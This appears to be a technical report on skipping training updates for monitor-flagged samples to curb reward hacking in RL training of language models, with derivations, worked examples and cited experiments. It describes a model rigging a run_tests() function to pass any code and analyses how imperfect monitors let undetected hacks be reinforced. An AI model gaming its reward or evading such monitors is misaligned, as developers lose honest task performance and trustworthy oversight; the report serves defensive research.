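# Skipping updates on constraint-violating samples as a defence against reward hacking

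## What skipping an update means and what it is meant to prevent

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program scores it, and the trainer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after the initial training on text, especially for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. The scoring program rarely captures everything its designers want, so a model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task. One proposed defence is to have a second program look for such answers and to leave whatever it flags out of training. Papers call this screening or filtering, but it can also be called skipping, because the trainer skips the parameter update that a flagged answer would have caused.

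Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming exercises from the website LeetCode. Every prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. That function held the real test cases, but the model could replace it by writing its own function of the same name. A replacement containing only `return` passes any code, so the model earned full marks without solving the exercise. Without intervention, the model learned this trick within about 100 training steps. To skip updates in this setting, a classifier would flag each answer that contains a rigged test function, and the trainer would drop the flagged answers and compute the next update from the rest.

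The rigged test is an instance of reward hacking, which means gaining high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes it with two quantities. The true reward captures what the developers want, but nobody can observe it directly during training. The proxy reward is the score that training uses in its place. Hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards answers that score well on the proxy and worse on the true reward. In the LeetCode case, the true reward is whether the code solves the problem, and the proxy is whether `run_tests()` raises an error.

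The exact definition of a hack matters to anyone who builds a classifier, because a model can overwrite the test function and still solve the problem. *Steering RL Training* counts an answer as a hack only if it passes its own tests and fails the real ones, so a correct answer that also overwrites the test function does not count.

Over-optimisation is a broader problem in which training pushes so hard on a proxy reward that the proxy keeps rising while true performance falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hacks can cause over-optimisation, but it can also develop gradually, as when a reward model slightly favours long answers and the answers become wordier over time. No single answer in such a run has to break a rule, so a classifier may find little to flag. Skipping updates suits violations that a test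 can recognise in an individual sample.

Skipping updates is meant to prevent more than inflated test scores. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that reward hacking could generalise to worse conduct, including deception and sabotage of research.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning the model goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In a policy-gradient step the policy writes some answers, the scoring program gives each a reward, and the trainer compares each reward with a reference value, the baseline. The reward minus the baseline is the answer's advantage. The trainer then moves the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely:

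$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here θ is the parameters and η is the step size. The prompt x has N answers, each answer y_i has reward r_i, and b is the baseline. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make y_i more probable. Skipping a sample removes its term from the sum.

The same advantage applies to every part of an answer. If a hacked answer contains thirty lines of decent code and two lines of rigged test code, skipping the update means the model learns from none of them.

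The main experiments on skipping use a version of this step called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeek team proposed in its work on mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The usual formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage therefore measures only how an answer compares with the others for that prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why GRPO often draws far more answers per prompt than other methods.

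*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up on the same coding task, gives 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. Training samples 16 answers per prompt, but eight are enough for an example. Suppose one answer solves the problem, one rigs the tests, and six compile but fail. The solution and the rigged answer earn 3.5 each and the failures earn 0.5 each, for an average of 1.25. The two high scorers therefore each have an advantage of +2.25, and each failure has −0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 1.3, only rescales these advantages, so the update favours the hack exactly as much as the honest solution.

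### The constraint classifier

A constraint classifier, which papers often call a "monitor", is any test that flags a sample as violating a constraint. It can be a plain rule, such as a search for a new definition of `run_tests`. It can be a probe, a small statistical model that scores how closely the language model's internal activations resemble those from known bad behaviour. Or it can be a judge, a second language model that grades the answer against written instructions. Probes and many judges produce a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which a sample is flagged.

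Recall is the share of violating samples that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent samples that it flags. A missed violation is one that scores below the threshold, so it is kept and shapes the update along with the honest answers. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Wong and colleagues measured them at three thresholds for one probe on the coding task. The table applies their rates to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 samples, 200 of them violations.

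| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Innocent flagged | Innocent kept | Violations among kept samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 26 | 174 | 6 | 794 | 18% |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 102 | 98 | 77 | 723 | 12% |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 176 | 24 | 318 | 482 | 5% |

Skipping at the strictest threshold barely changes the batch, lowering the share of violations from 20% to 18%. The loosest threshold removes most of the violations, but it also removes 318 compliant answers and leaves only about half the batch for training. Accuracy, the figure people tend to quote, barely reflects this difference. On Wong and colleagues' test data, the probe was 67% accurate at the strictest threshold and 70% accurate at the loosest, but the share of violations it missed fell from 87% to 12%.

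The thresholds also transferred poorly to coding problems. The researchers had set them on a separate collection of deceptive and honest text, aiming for false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On answers to coding problems, the 5% and 10% thresholds gave rates of roughly 10% and 40%. These rates were measured on a fixed set of answers and may shift during training, which keeps changing what the policy writes.

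The pattern of a classifier's errors matters as much as their number. When a classifier misses one violation in ten at random, no style of answer evades it more often than another. But if its errors are systematic, such as missing violations that come with a reassuring comment, a policy can learn to write that comment.

### Four ways to treat a flagged sample

If the classifier flags the rigged answer in the group of eight, the trainer can skip it. In Wong and colleagues' implementation, the flagged answer is left out of the group's average and standard deviation, and its policy-gradient term is set to zero, so the update pushes the model neither towards it nor away from it. The flagged answer still affects the update through the loss's KL term, which holds the model close to its starting point. The researchers keep this term for flagged samples so that runs with and without skipping stay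 comparable. A trainer could instead delete the policy-gradient term but leave the reward in the average, which would change the advantages of all the other answers.

Giving the sample zero reward resembles skipping it, but the sample still contributes to the update. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a grader that sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero and then recomputes the group's statistics. In the group of eight, the average drops to 0.81 and the rigged answer's advantage becomes −0.81, so the update makes it less likely. Zero reward has this effect only if the group's average reward is above zero. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training method for mathematical reasoning, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under that scheme, a hack with zero reward among seven wrong answers would have an advantage of about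 +0.88, and training would continue to make it more likely.

A penalty keeps the sample in the update but lowers its reward. *Steering RL Training* sets the penalty equal to the reward for correctness, which reduces the rigged answer's reward from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as an honest attempt that fails. The rigged answer's advantage is then −0.375. The penalty is milder than zero reward here only because the answer keeps its half point for compiling. Trainers can make the penalty larger or let it grow with the classifier's score. The drawback is that if the classifier flags the one honest solution by mistake, a penalty trains the policy to avoid correct code, whereas skipping only wastes the sample.

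The last option, gradient routing, lets the model learn the hack but tries to confine it to parameters that the trainer can delete. Ward and colleagues add two sets of new parameters to the model. Flagged samples update only one of the sets, unflagged samples update both, and after training the researchers delete the set that the flagged samples updated. The classifier doesn't change the reward, so the rigged answer keeps its 3.5 points and a strongly positive advantage.

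Skipping is milder than a penalty, which is both an advantage and a weakness. Skipping a flagged hack avoids reinforcing it but doesn't push the policy away from hacking, so any discouragement has to come from the remaining samples.

### Where skipping came from

Skipping updates is a form of rejection sampling, which means generating many candidates, testing them and keeping the ones that pass. With language models, this usually means fine-tuning on the accepted answers as if they were examples written by a person. In the formula above, rejection sampling corresponds to a baseline of zero, with a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Skipping a rejected answer then has the same effect as giving it zero reward, but the two differ when the baseline is nonzero.

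Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, used such a filter before reinforcement learning. They removed every hacking example from the initial fine-tuning data, and hacking stayed near zero through the reinforcement learning that followed. This result is encouraging for cleaning the starting data, but it is weaker evidence about filtering during reinforcement learning, where the policy writes new answers at every step and the samples the trainer drops affect what the policy writes later.

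*Steering RL Training* names DAPO as a precedent for dropping samples inside the training loop. Yu and colleagues drop every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and draw further prompts until the batch is full. Equal rewards make every advantage in such a group zero, so dropping it makes room for useful samples without changing the direction of the update. Dropping a hack is a much bigger intervention, since a successful hack usually has one of the highest rewards in its group.

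The same paper also describes a method closer to skipping updates on constraint-violating samples. Training runs cap the length of an answer, and the common practice was to penalise any answer that reached the cap. Yu and colleagues argued that this penalises sound reasoning for being long, so they masked the loss of truncated answers instead. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36. They later added a graded length penalty, and the score rose from 38 to 41, so even here they ended up wanting some active discouragement. The comparison with hacking is limited, because an answer cut off before its conclusion would seldom have earned the reward, while a hack earns it in full.

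In December 2025 Wong, Engels and Nanda wrote that they knew of no earlier work that used screening specifically against reward hacking. The two DAPO rules don't contradict this, because neither looks for hacks. But a company could have been dropping hacked samples without publishing the fact, so who did it first is unconfirmed. By October 2026 the practice had appeared in developers' own reports. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), on a model for command-line work, lists excluding confirmed hacking trajectories from training among its safeguards.

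### Three questions for the evidence

Arguments about whether skipping works often mix up questions that need different evidence. One is whether the policy can fool the classifier. Researchers have to compare the flags with true labels throughout training to find out, because a classifier that is accurate beforehand may not stay accurate. Another is whether dropping samples could distort learning even if every flag were right. Each skip shrinks the batch, may shift the group average, and discards any good code in the flagged answer. Experiments with perfect labels can isolate that effect.

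Testing whether skipping updates makes trained models hack less, and by how much compared with a penalty on the same samples, takes repeated runs and a count of hacks that doesn't depend on the classifier. A single run could mislead badly, because most runs in the 2025 study produced either no hacking or a lot of it. Wong and colleagues ran each of their experiments ten times. The classifier's own count isn't enough because the number of flagged samples falls whether the policy stops hacking or learns to hack undetected.

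## How dropping samples changes the learning signal

Skipping a flagged hack removes its term from the update, but the hack can still affect training through the baseline. If its reward still counts towards the group's average, it raises the baseline that every honest answer is compared against, and the update keeps part of the incentive to hack. The derivation below gives the size of the remaining incentive. It starts from a standard formula, but the derivation and worked examples are original to this report.

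### The expected update

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) use a variant of GRPO without its normalisation terms. They point out that with one update per batch, this variant reduces to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, with the group's average reward as the baseline. This simplification also makes skipping easy to analyse.

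Take a single prompt and a fixed classifier. Let m(y) be 1 if the trainer keeps answer y and 0 if the classifier flags it. Skipping multiplies each answer's term by m(y), so the expected update, averaged over everything the policy might write, is

$$g = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, m(y)\,\big(r(y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The probability of an answer times the gradient of its log-probability equals the gradient of the probability itself. This turns the sum into

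$$g = \sum_y m(y)\,\big(r(y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y)$$

The flags and rewards don't depend on the policy's parameters, and the derivation treats b as a fixed number. The gradient can therefore move outside the sum:

$$g = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, m(y)\, r(y) \;-\; b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, m(y)$$

The second sum is the probability that the trainer keeps a sample, written ρ. If K is the mean reward of the kept samples, the first sum is ρK. The product rule then gives

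$$g = \nabla_\theta(\rho K) - b\,\nabla_\theta\rho = \rho\,\nabla_\theta K + (K-b)\,\nabla_\theta \rho$$

The first term raises the average reward of the answers that get through, so it reinforces any violation that the classifier misses. The second term changes ρ directly. If every flag is right, the violation rate is 1 − ρ, so violations fall when K − b is positive and rise when it is negative.

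The same algebra works for a penalty. Suppose the trainer keeps the flagged answers in the update but changes their reward to p. They add (p − b) times the gradient of 1 − ρ, and the total becomes

$$g_{\text{penalty}} = \rho\,\nabla_\theta K + (K-p)\,\nabla_\theta \rho$$

The baseline b has dropped out, which is the textbook result that a baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient. That result holds only when every sample contributes to the update, so b stays in the formula when some samples are skipped.

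The two expressions are identical when p equals b. Skipping is therefore equivalent to giving every flagged sample a reward of b, which makes its advantage zero.

### Three choices of baseline

If the baseline is the mean reward of the kept samples, b equals K and the second term vanishes, so the update does not directly raise or lower the violation rate. That rate can change only through the first term, as the policy gets better or worse at the answers the trainer keeps.

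A baseline averaged over all samples behaves differently. Let F be the reward of a flagged hack. The average is then ρK + (1 − ρ)F, and the pressure on ρ becomes

$$K - b = (1-\rho)(K-F)$$

Successful hacks usually score higher than the average honest answer, so K − F is negative and training pushes the violation rate up. Without any intervention, the direct push would be K − F. Skipping with this baseline leaves a share of that push equal to the share of samples flagged, so 5% remains when hacks are 5% of the samples and half remains when they are half. Using this baseline is therefore a mistake that does the most damage after hacking has spread.

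If the baseline is zero, skipping the update on a flagged answer has the same effect as giving that answer zero reward. This discourages hacks only while the average reward of the kept answers is positive.

Ward and colleagues avoid the second case in their gradient-routing algorithm. They compute each answer's advantage as its reward minus the mean reward of the unflagged answers in its group. They reason that flagged answers tend to have high rewards, so an ordinary group average would give the remaining answers a negative average advantage. They found that this negative average made performance less stable after they deleted the parameters meant to absorb the hacks. Wong and colleagues also leave flagged answers out of the average.

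Ward and colleagues justify their rule by saying that policy gradients are baseline-invariant, so changing the baseline doesn't affect what the policy learns in expectation, apart from small errors from finite groups. But the derivation suggests that, for parameters that flagged samples don't update, lowering the baseline from 1.625 to 1.0 adds 0.625 times the gradient of ρ to their expected update, however large the group is. In gradient routing, the second set of parameters receives doubled updates from flagged samples, which shifts it in the opposite direction. The two shifts roughly cancel if both sets are active and respond alike. A trainer who only skips samples has no second set to offset the shift, so the choice of baseline changes what the policy learns.

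### A worked group of 16

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to one coding problem, with the rewards used earlier. Four are hacks that earn 3.5 each, and the classifier flags all of them. Two correct answers also earn 3.5 each, and ten wrong answers earn 0.5 each. The rewards add up to 26, so the average over all 16 answers is 1.625. The twelve honest answers earn 12 in total, so the average without the hacks is 1.0.

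We can measure how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from hacking by using a simplified policy that has only three kinds of answer and gives each a score called a logit. A higher logit makes that kind of answer more probable relative to the others. If the probabilities match each kind's share of the group, a hack has a probability of 0.25. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the hack's logit is then 0.75 for a hack and −0.25 for any other answer.

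When the trainer skips the hacks but still uses the average reward over all samples as the baseline, the honest answers' advantages add up to 12 − 12 × 1.625, or −7.5. Multiplying by −0.25 and dividing by 16 gives a push of +0.117 on the hack's logit. The update therefore makes honest answers less likely overall and hacks more likely, even though no hack contributes a term. If the baseline is the average over only the kept samples, the honest advantages add up to zero and the push is zero.

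A penalty that cuts each hack's reward to 0.5 lowers the group's average to 0.875. Each hack then has an advantage of −0.375, and the honest advantages add up to +1.5. The push on the hack's logit is (4 × −0.375 × 0.75 + 1.5 × −0.25) / 16, or −0.094. The table gives the pushes on all three logits before any division by the standard deviation. Its last column converts them into the initial change in the hack's probability per unit of step size, for a small step.

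| Treatment of the four hacks | Hack's logit | Correct answer's logit | Wrong answer's logit | Initial change in hack probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +0.469 | +0.234 | −0.703 | +0.190 |
| Skip, full average as baseline | +0.117 | +0.293 | −0.410 | +0.077 |
| Skip, kept average as baseline | 0 | +0.313 | −0.313 | +0.039 |
| Penalty, reward cut to 0.5 | −0.094 | +0.328 | −0.234 | +0.009 |
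| Zero reward, or skip with baseline zero | −0.188 | +0.344 | −0.156 | −0.021 |

The hack's probability can rise even when its logit stays constant. Under skipping with the kept average, the update lowers the wrong answers' logit and raises the correct answers' logit by the same amount. Wrong answers start out five times as common, so they lose more probability than the correct answers gain, and some of the difference goes to hacks. Even with the penalty, the hack's probability rises slightly at first, because wrong answers are more common and the update lowers their logit more.

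In this small model, when training uses skipping with the kept average, the hack's share rises from 25% to about 31%, peaking when correct and wrong answers are equally common. It then falls, but only because the policy learns to solve the problem. The share is back at 25% when correct answers reach 62.5%, and it keeps falling as they become more common.

When the policy can't solve a problem, there are no correct honest answers to reinforce. Suppose all twelve honest answers are wrong. Under the kept average, each has an advantage of zero, so the group produces no update and the hack's probability doesn't change. Under the full average of 1.25, each honest answer would have an advantage of −0.75. Because the hacks are dropped, the update would only discourage honest attempts.

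The equivalence also shows how much deterrence the trainer loses by skipping instead of penalising. In the first group, skipping with the kept average treats a hack as worth 1.0, while the penalty makes it worth 0.5. The gap is three points times the share of kept answers that are correct. It ranges from zero when honest attempts always fail, where neither method exerts any direct pressure, to three points when they always succeed.

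### Hacks compared with honest failures

Because a skipped hack is treated as worth the kept average, a policy that is likely to fail would do better under the training signal by getting flagged. In the worked group, a skipped hack is worth 1.0, while an honest failure is worth 0.5.

Suppose the policy first writes a solution and then decides whether to add a rigged test function. The labels are perfect, so the classifier flags an answer only if a rigged test hides a wrong solution. Fourteen of the 16 solutions are wrong, and the policy rigs the tests for four of them. The other ten have an advantage of −0.5, which applies to every part of the answer, including the decision to stop without rigging the tests. The update therefore makes the policy less likely to leave the tests alone after a wrong solution. The push towards rigging is one sixth as strong as it would be without intervention.

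The first term of the derivation, ρ∇K, already contains this effect, because K measures success only among the answers that the trainer keeps. If seven of the fourteen bad solutions were hacks instead of four, K would rise from 1.0 to about 1.17 with the same two correct answers. Reducing the reward for a hack to 0.5, the same as for an honest failure, removes this incentive, and a larger penalty makes a hack earn less than an honest failure.

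However, the same update also makes correct solutions more likely, which leaves fewer failures for the policy to hide. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the policy learns the task compared with how quickly it learns rigging. The incentive to hide failures may have contributed to the hacking that Wong and colleagues saw in some runs with perfect labels, although they explain it differently.

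### Smaller groups and noisier updates

Skipping also leaves less data to learn from. At the loosest probe threshold described earlier, the classifier lets through 506 samples in a hypothetical batch of 1,000. Wong and colleagues use batches of 256 answers, so the same proportion would leave about 130. If the samples are independent and vary by similar amounts, halving their number makes the estimated gradient about 40% noisier relative to its size.

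A trainer can divide the sum by the original number of samples or by the number kept. Dividing by the original number shrinks the update as more samples drop out, matching the factor ρ in the derivation. Dividing by the number kept restores the update's size but doesn't recover the information in the dropped samples.

The choice matters less with Adam, a common optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the gradient's magnitude. If skipping halves every gradient for long enough, Adam largely restores the step size, and each step is then noisier. Adam would also have cancelled the deliberate changes in scale in gradient routing, so Ward and colleagues estimate the magnitude from the gradient before routing. Wong and colleagues use AdamW, a version of Adam.

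Dropping samples weakens the learning signal more for some prompts than for others. The baseline is the average reward of the kept answers, so each answer's own reward pulls the baseline towards itself, especially in a small group. Ward and colleagues note that with n kept answers, each advantage is 1 − 1/n times what it would be if the baseline were computed from the other answers alone. If only one answer is kept, its reward equals the baseline and its advantage is zero.

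Combining that factor with the number of kept answers gives the prompt's expected weight in the update. If the trainer still divides by the original 16, a prompt with n kept answers has (n − 1)/15 of a full group's weight. The next table also shows how often the kept answers include both a correct and a wrong one, assuming each is correct with probability one in six, as in the worked group. If the kept answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero.

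| Answers kept out of 16 | Expected weight of the prompt | Chance of both correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 95% |
| 12 | 73% | 89% |
| 8 | 47% | 77% |
| 4 | 20% | 52% |
| 2 | 7% | 28% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The weights already account for uninformative groups, so the two columns shouldn't be multiplied together. The weights also leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the balance between groups.

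Wong and colleagues report that heavy screening in their runs left some groups with too few answers to produce usable advantages. The number of such groups rose sharply, which reduced the effective batch size. The affected prompts are those on which the policy hacks most, where it would benefit most from practising honest solutions. If it hacks 15 times out of 16 on a prompt, skipping those samples removes both the pressure to hack and the signal for solving the problem properly.

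A trainer could draw more answers to the same prompt until 16 have passed the classifier. That takes about 21 attempts on average if the classifier flags a quarter of answers, and 64 if it flags three quarters. Filling the batch with other prompts, as DAPO does to replace groups with equal rewards, would take less compute, but the extra samples would come mostly from prompts on which the policy seldom hacks, so the imbalance would remain.

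The harm from false positives goes beyond the lost data. When the average is taken over the kept samples, skipping a correct answer has the same effect as giving it the average reward instead of 3.5, which removes a strong positive signal. Skipping a wrong answer by mistake removes its negative advantage. If the classifier flags answers that violate no constraint at random, these errors mainly slow learning down. If it tends to flag one style of correct answer, the policy learns that style more slowly than others, even though no update discourages it.

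### The KL term on skipped samples

For flagged samples, Wong and colleagues still apply the KL term, which pulls the model towards the starting model. Ward and colleagues stop a flagged sample's entire gradient, including the KL term, from reaching the parameters they intend to keep.

If the starting model rarely hacks, the KL term discourages a hack that has since become common, so keeping the term on flagged samples preserves a little direct pressure against it, which the derivation leaves out. This pressure is probably weak in Wong and colleagues' runs, where the term has a weight of only 0.001, while a correct answer in the worked group has a normalised advantage of about 2.2.

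Dropping the term also has different effects in different experiments. Ward and colleagues give it a weight of 0.05 for the very small SmolLM2-135M but zero for the much larger Qwen3-8B, so dropping it makes no difference in the Qwen runs.

### Effects through shared parameters

The three-logit example gives each kind of answer its own adjustable number. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update from an honest answer can also change the probability of a hack. To first order, one kept sample changes ρ by

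$$\Delta\rho_i \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\,(r_i-b)\;\nabla_\theta\rho \cdot \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

The dot product measures whether making this answer more likely also makes unflagged answers more likely in general. Training on a correct answer may also make hacked answers more likely if their code is very similar. A wrong answer that closely resembles hacked answers may make them less likely, because its advantage is negative. These effects don't necessarily cancel when the baseline equals K, because they depend on which answers resemble the hacks as well as on the sum of the advantages.

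*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how strong such spillover can be in game-playing agents. It studies actions that are valid in only a few situations. In one example, an agent walks along a corridor towards a staircase. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training lowers its score there. Because the policy shares parameters between the two places, "descend" has also become unlikely at the staircase by the time the agent arrives.

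They prove that if every action starts out equally likely, the probability of the action at the unvisited staircase shrinks at least exponentially with the accumulated push. The proof assumes that the invalid action is strictly worse than the best valid one, that the network's internal features for the staircase overlap with those for the corridor, and that each action's score is a linear function of those features. In trained networks, Zabounidis and colleagues measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between the features of visited and unvisited states.

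The comparison with skipping is loose. Their "masking" remedy removes invalid actions from the agent's options, while skipping leaves the hack available and only drops the sample from the update. Their theorem also concerns negative updates that spread to useful actions, but the risk with skipping is that the remaining positive updates spread to harmful ones. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a behaviour stays fixed just because it is left out of the updates.

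Under the strict definition of a hack, a correct answer that also overwrites the test function is kept for training, so its high reward reinforces the overwriting along with the solution. A trainer can reduce this by flagging every attempt to overwrite the tests, successful or not, but doing so discards more correct code.

### Where real updates depart from the derivation

The derivation weights every answer equally, but the loss that Ward and colleagues use averages over the tokens in an answer, which gives a long answer's gradient less weight than a short one's. Suppose the two correct answers in the worked group are 300 tokens long and the ten wrong ones are 200. The twelve advantages add up to zero, but once each is divided by its answer's length, the negative ones outweigh the positive ones. The update then pushes away from honest answers overall, as it would with a baseline somewhat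 above K. If the correct answers were shorter than the wrong ones, the effect would be the opposite.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the updates. Wong and colleagues compute it from the kept answers, which gives 1.12 in the worked group. Ward and colleagues compute it from all 16 answers, including the hacks, which gives 1.45. A correct answer's advantage is about 2.24 under the first rule and 1.72 under the second. Both rules preserve the sign of each advantage but change how much one prompt counts compared with another. The derivation doesn't address this effect because it covers only one prompt.

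Clipping stops the loss from rewarding further movement in a token's probability once training has moved it by a set amount. It has no effect when the trainer makes a single update from freshly written answers, because the policy hasn't moved yet. With several updates per batch, it can remove the gradients from some answers but not others. For Qwen3-8B, Ward and colleagues let a token's probability rise by 28% but fall by only 20% before clipping takes effect. The kept samples' advantages may then no longer balance, even if they added up to zero at the start of the batch.

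The assumption of a fixed classifier fails for a probe that reads the policy's own activations. The policy-gradient formula still describes each update, because the trainer treats the flags as given. But an update may also change the activations, and therefore the flag, for exactly the same text. This can change ρ in a way the formula doesn't track, so a rise in ρ would not imply that the policy had stopped violating the constraint.

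## What a policy gains when the classifier misses some violations

A perfect classifier keeps every hack out of the update, but a real one misses some, and each missed hack enters the update with its full reward. If the baseline is K, the mean reward of the answers the classifier lets through, the expected update is ρ∇K, so training raises K. Flagged answers don't affect K. Training therefore favours the answers that earn the most reward without being flagged. If those are hacks, more training makes them more common. The arithmetic in this section extends the earlier derivation and is original unless a source is named.

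On the coding task, a hack the classifier misses and a correct solution both earn 3.5, so K doesn't distinguish between them. A policy that can learn to solve a problem every time can reach the highest possible K without hacking. Otherwise, it can reach that K only through missed hacks.

Better recall doesn't change this optimum. Suppose the classifier flags 99% of hacks at random. If a policy always hacks, the trainer drops 99 of every 100 answers, but the remaining answer gets a reward of 3.5, so K is 3.5. A policy that solves the problem honestly 60% of the time has a K of 2.3. In practice, training would stall before the policy hacked every time, because almost every group would have fewer than two kept answers.

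### The average advantage of a hack

Let q be the classifier's recall and R the reward for a successful hack. The trainer skips a hack with probability q, which contributes nothing. Otherwise the hack's advantage is R − K. The average is

$$(1-q)\,(R-K)$$

The policy's gain from hacking is positive whenever R exceeds K and recall is below 1. Raising recall shrinks this gain but can't make it negative, so skipping updates can't by itself penalize hacking.

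The condition that R exceeds K matters. Wong and colleagues also trained a model to give medical advice, where a correct answer earns 1.0 and agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis earns 0.5. Once the kept answers average more than 0.5, agreeing with a wrong diagnosis has a negative advantage even if the classifier misses it. The coding task lacks this protection because no honest answer can earn more than a successful hack.

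In the earlier group of 16, with four hacks, two correct answers and ten wrong ones, a classifier with 90% recall would miss 0.4 hacks on average. That raises K from 1.0 to about 1.08. Each hack then has an average advantage of 0.24, compared with 2.42 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one.

A classifier with 90% recall also removes less than 90% of the incentive to hack. Suppose half the answers are hacks and the other half are wrong. Without intervention, each hack has an advantage of 1.5. With skipping, the average advantage per hack is 0.27, counting skipped hacks as zero. This is a cut of only 82%, because removing most of the hacks lowers K and increases the advantage of the remaining hacks. Dividing by the standard deviation of the kept rewards amplifies these rare high scores, and the cut falls to 68%.

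### The race between hacks and correct answers

Skipping can still work if correct answers become common before hacks do. In the softmax model with one logit for each kind of answer, the expected push on a logit is that answer's share of the samples times its average advantage. Hacks and correct answers earn the same reward when kept, so R − K cancels out of the comparison. If hacks have share h, correct answers have share c, and the false-positive rate is f, the hack's logit rises faster when

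$$\frac{h}{c} > \frac{1-f}{1-q}$$

At 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, hacks gain more than correct answers when the ratio of hacks to correct answers exceeds 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If 2% of samples are correct, hacks must therefore exceed 19% of samples to gain more, compared with 2% without a classifier. The ratio keeps rising if it is above 9.5 and keeps falling if it is below.

This makes hard problems riskier. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, hacks would need to make up 95% of samples to pull ahead, which is impossible because only 90% remain. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, hacks need to make up only about 1% of samples. If it never solves the problem, there are no correct solutions to compete with missed hacks. K is also lowest on the hardest problems, which gives each missed hack a larger advantage.

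The model treats every problem separately, but a language model that learns to hack on unsolved problems may also start hacking on problems it could have solved. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of 992 coding problems, on which the untrained model scored 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a classifier, every run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking began about 70 steps later. These runs support the idea that correct answers suppress hacking, but they didn't use skipping, so they don't test the ratio of 9.5.

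### When a penalty makes hacking unprofitable

A penalty can lower a hack's average reward below that of an honest failure. *Steering RL Training* works through the numbers for a simulated classifier that gives the right label 90% of the time, with errors at random. A flagged hack earns 0.5 and a missed one earns 3.5:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An ordinary wrong answer earns a reward of 0.5, so a hack still earns more on average. In the run this example is based on, hacks made up about a fifth of the samples by step 100. The researchers suggest raising the penalty to 4.0, which would lower the reward for a flagged hack to −0.5 and the average reward for all hacks to −0.10. They didn't report a run with the larger penalty.

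False positives change the break-even point slightly, because honest answers sometimes incur the penalty too. With a penalty of size P, a hack is worth R − qP on average. If an honest attempt would earn H without any penalty, it's worth H − fP. Hacking is the worse choice when

$$P > \frac{R-H}{q-f}$$

At 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the penalty must exceed 3.75 to make hacking worse than an attempt that always fails, so 4.0 is just enough. If the classifier flags honest answers as often as hacks, no penalty can do this.

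The denominator, recall minus the false-positive rate, is known as Youden's J. It also appears in research on errors by reward checkers, the programs that decide whether an answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors and explain that random errors scale the learning signal by J. However, J doesn't fully predict how training will go. One model in their survey collapsed when 30% of the labels were flipped, although the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

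The required penalty also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Wong and colleagues estimate that when the policy solves 35% of problems, an honest attempt is worth about 1.25 and a hack 0.8. Their figure for honest attempts is consistent with a 3.0 penalty on a tenth of them. On that basis, an honest attempt and a hack are worth the same at a success rate of 20%, so the original penalty discourages hacking on problems the policy solves more often than that and encourages it on harder ones. Under skipping, the two are worth the same only at a success rate of 100%.

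These are long-run averages, and a batch with only a few hacks can differ from them. If the policy writes five hacks, the chance that the classifier misses at least one is 41%. If it misses one and the other four are penalised by 3.0, the five hacks average a reward of 1.1. Two hacks with one missed would average 1.5, even with the larger penalty of 4.0. *Steering RL Training* describes its failed run as starting in a similar way, when a few missed hacks around step 50 briefly raised the average reward for hacking above the overall average.

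### Random and systematic errors

The penalty arithmetic assumes that the classifier is equally likely to miss any hack. That holds only for random errors, which *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines as errors that don't depend on the prompt or the answer once the true label is known. The rate of systematic errors can change during training.

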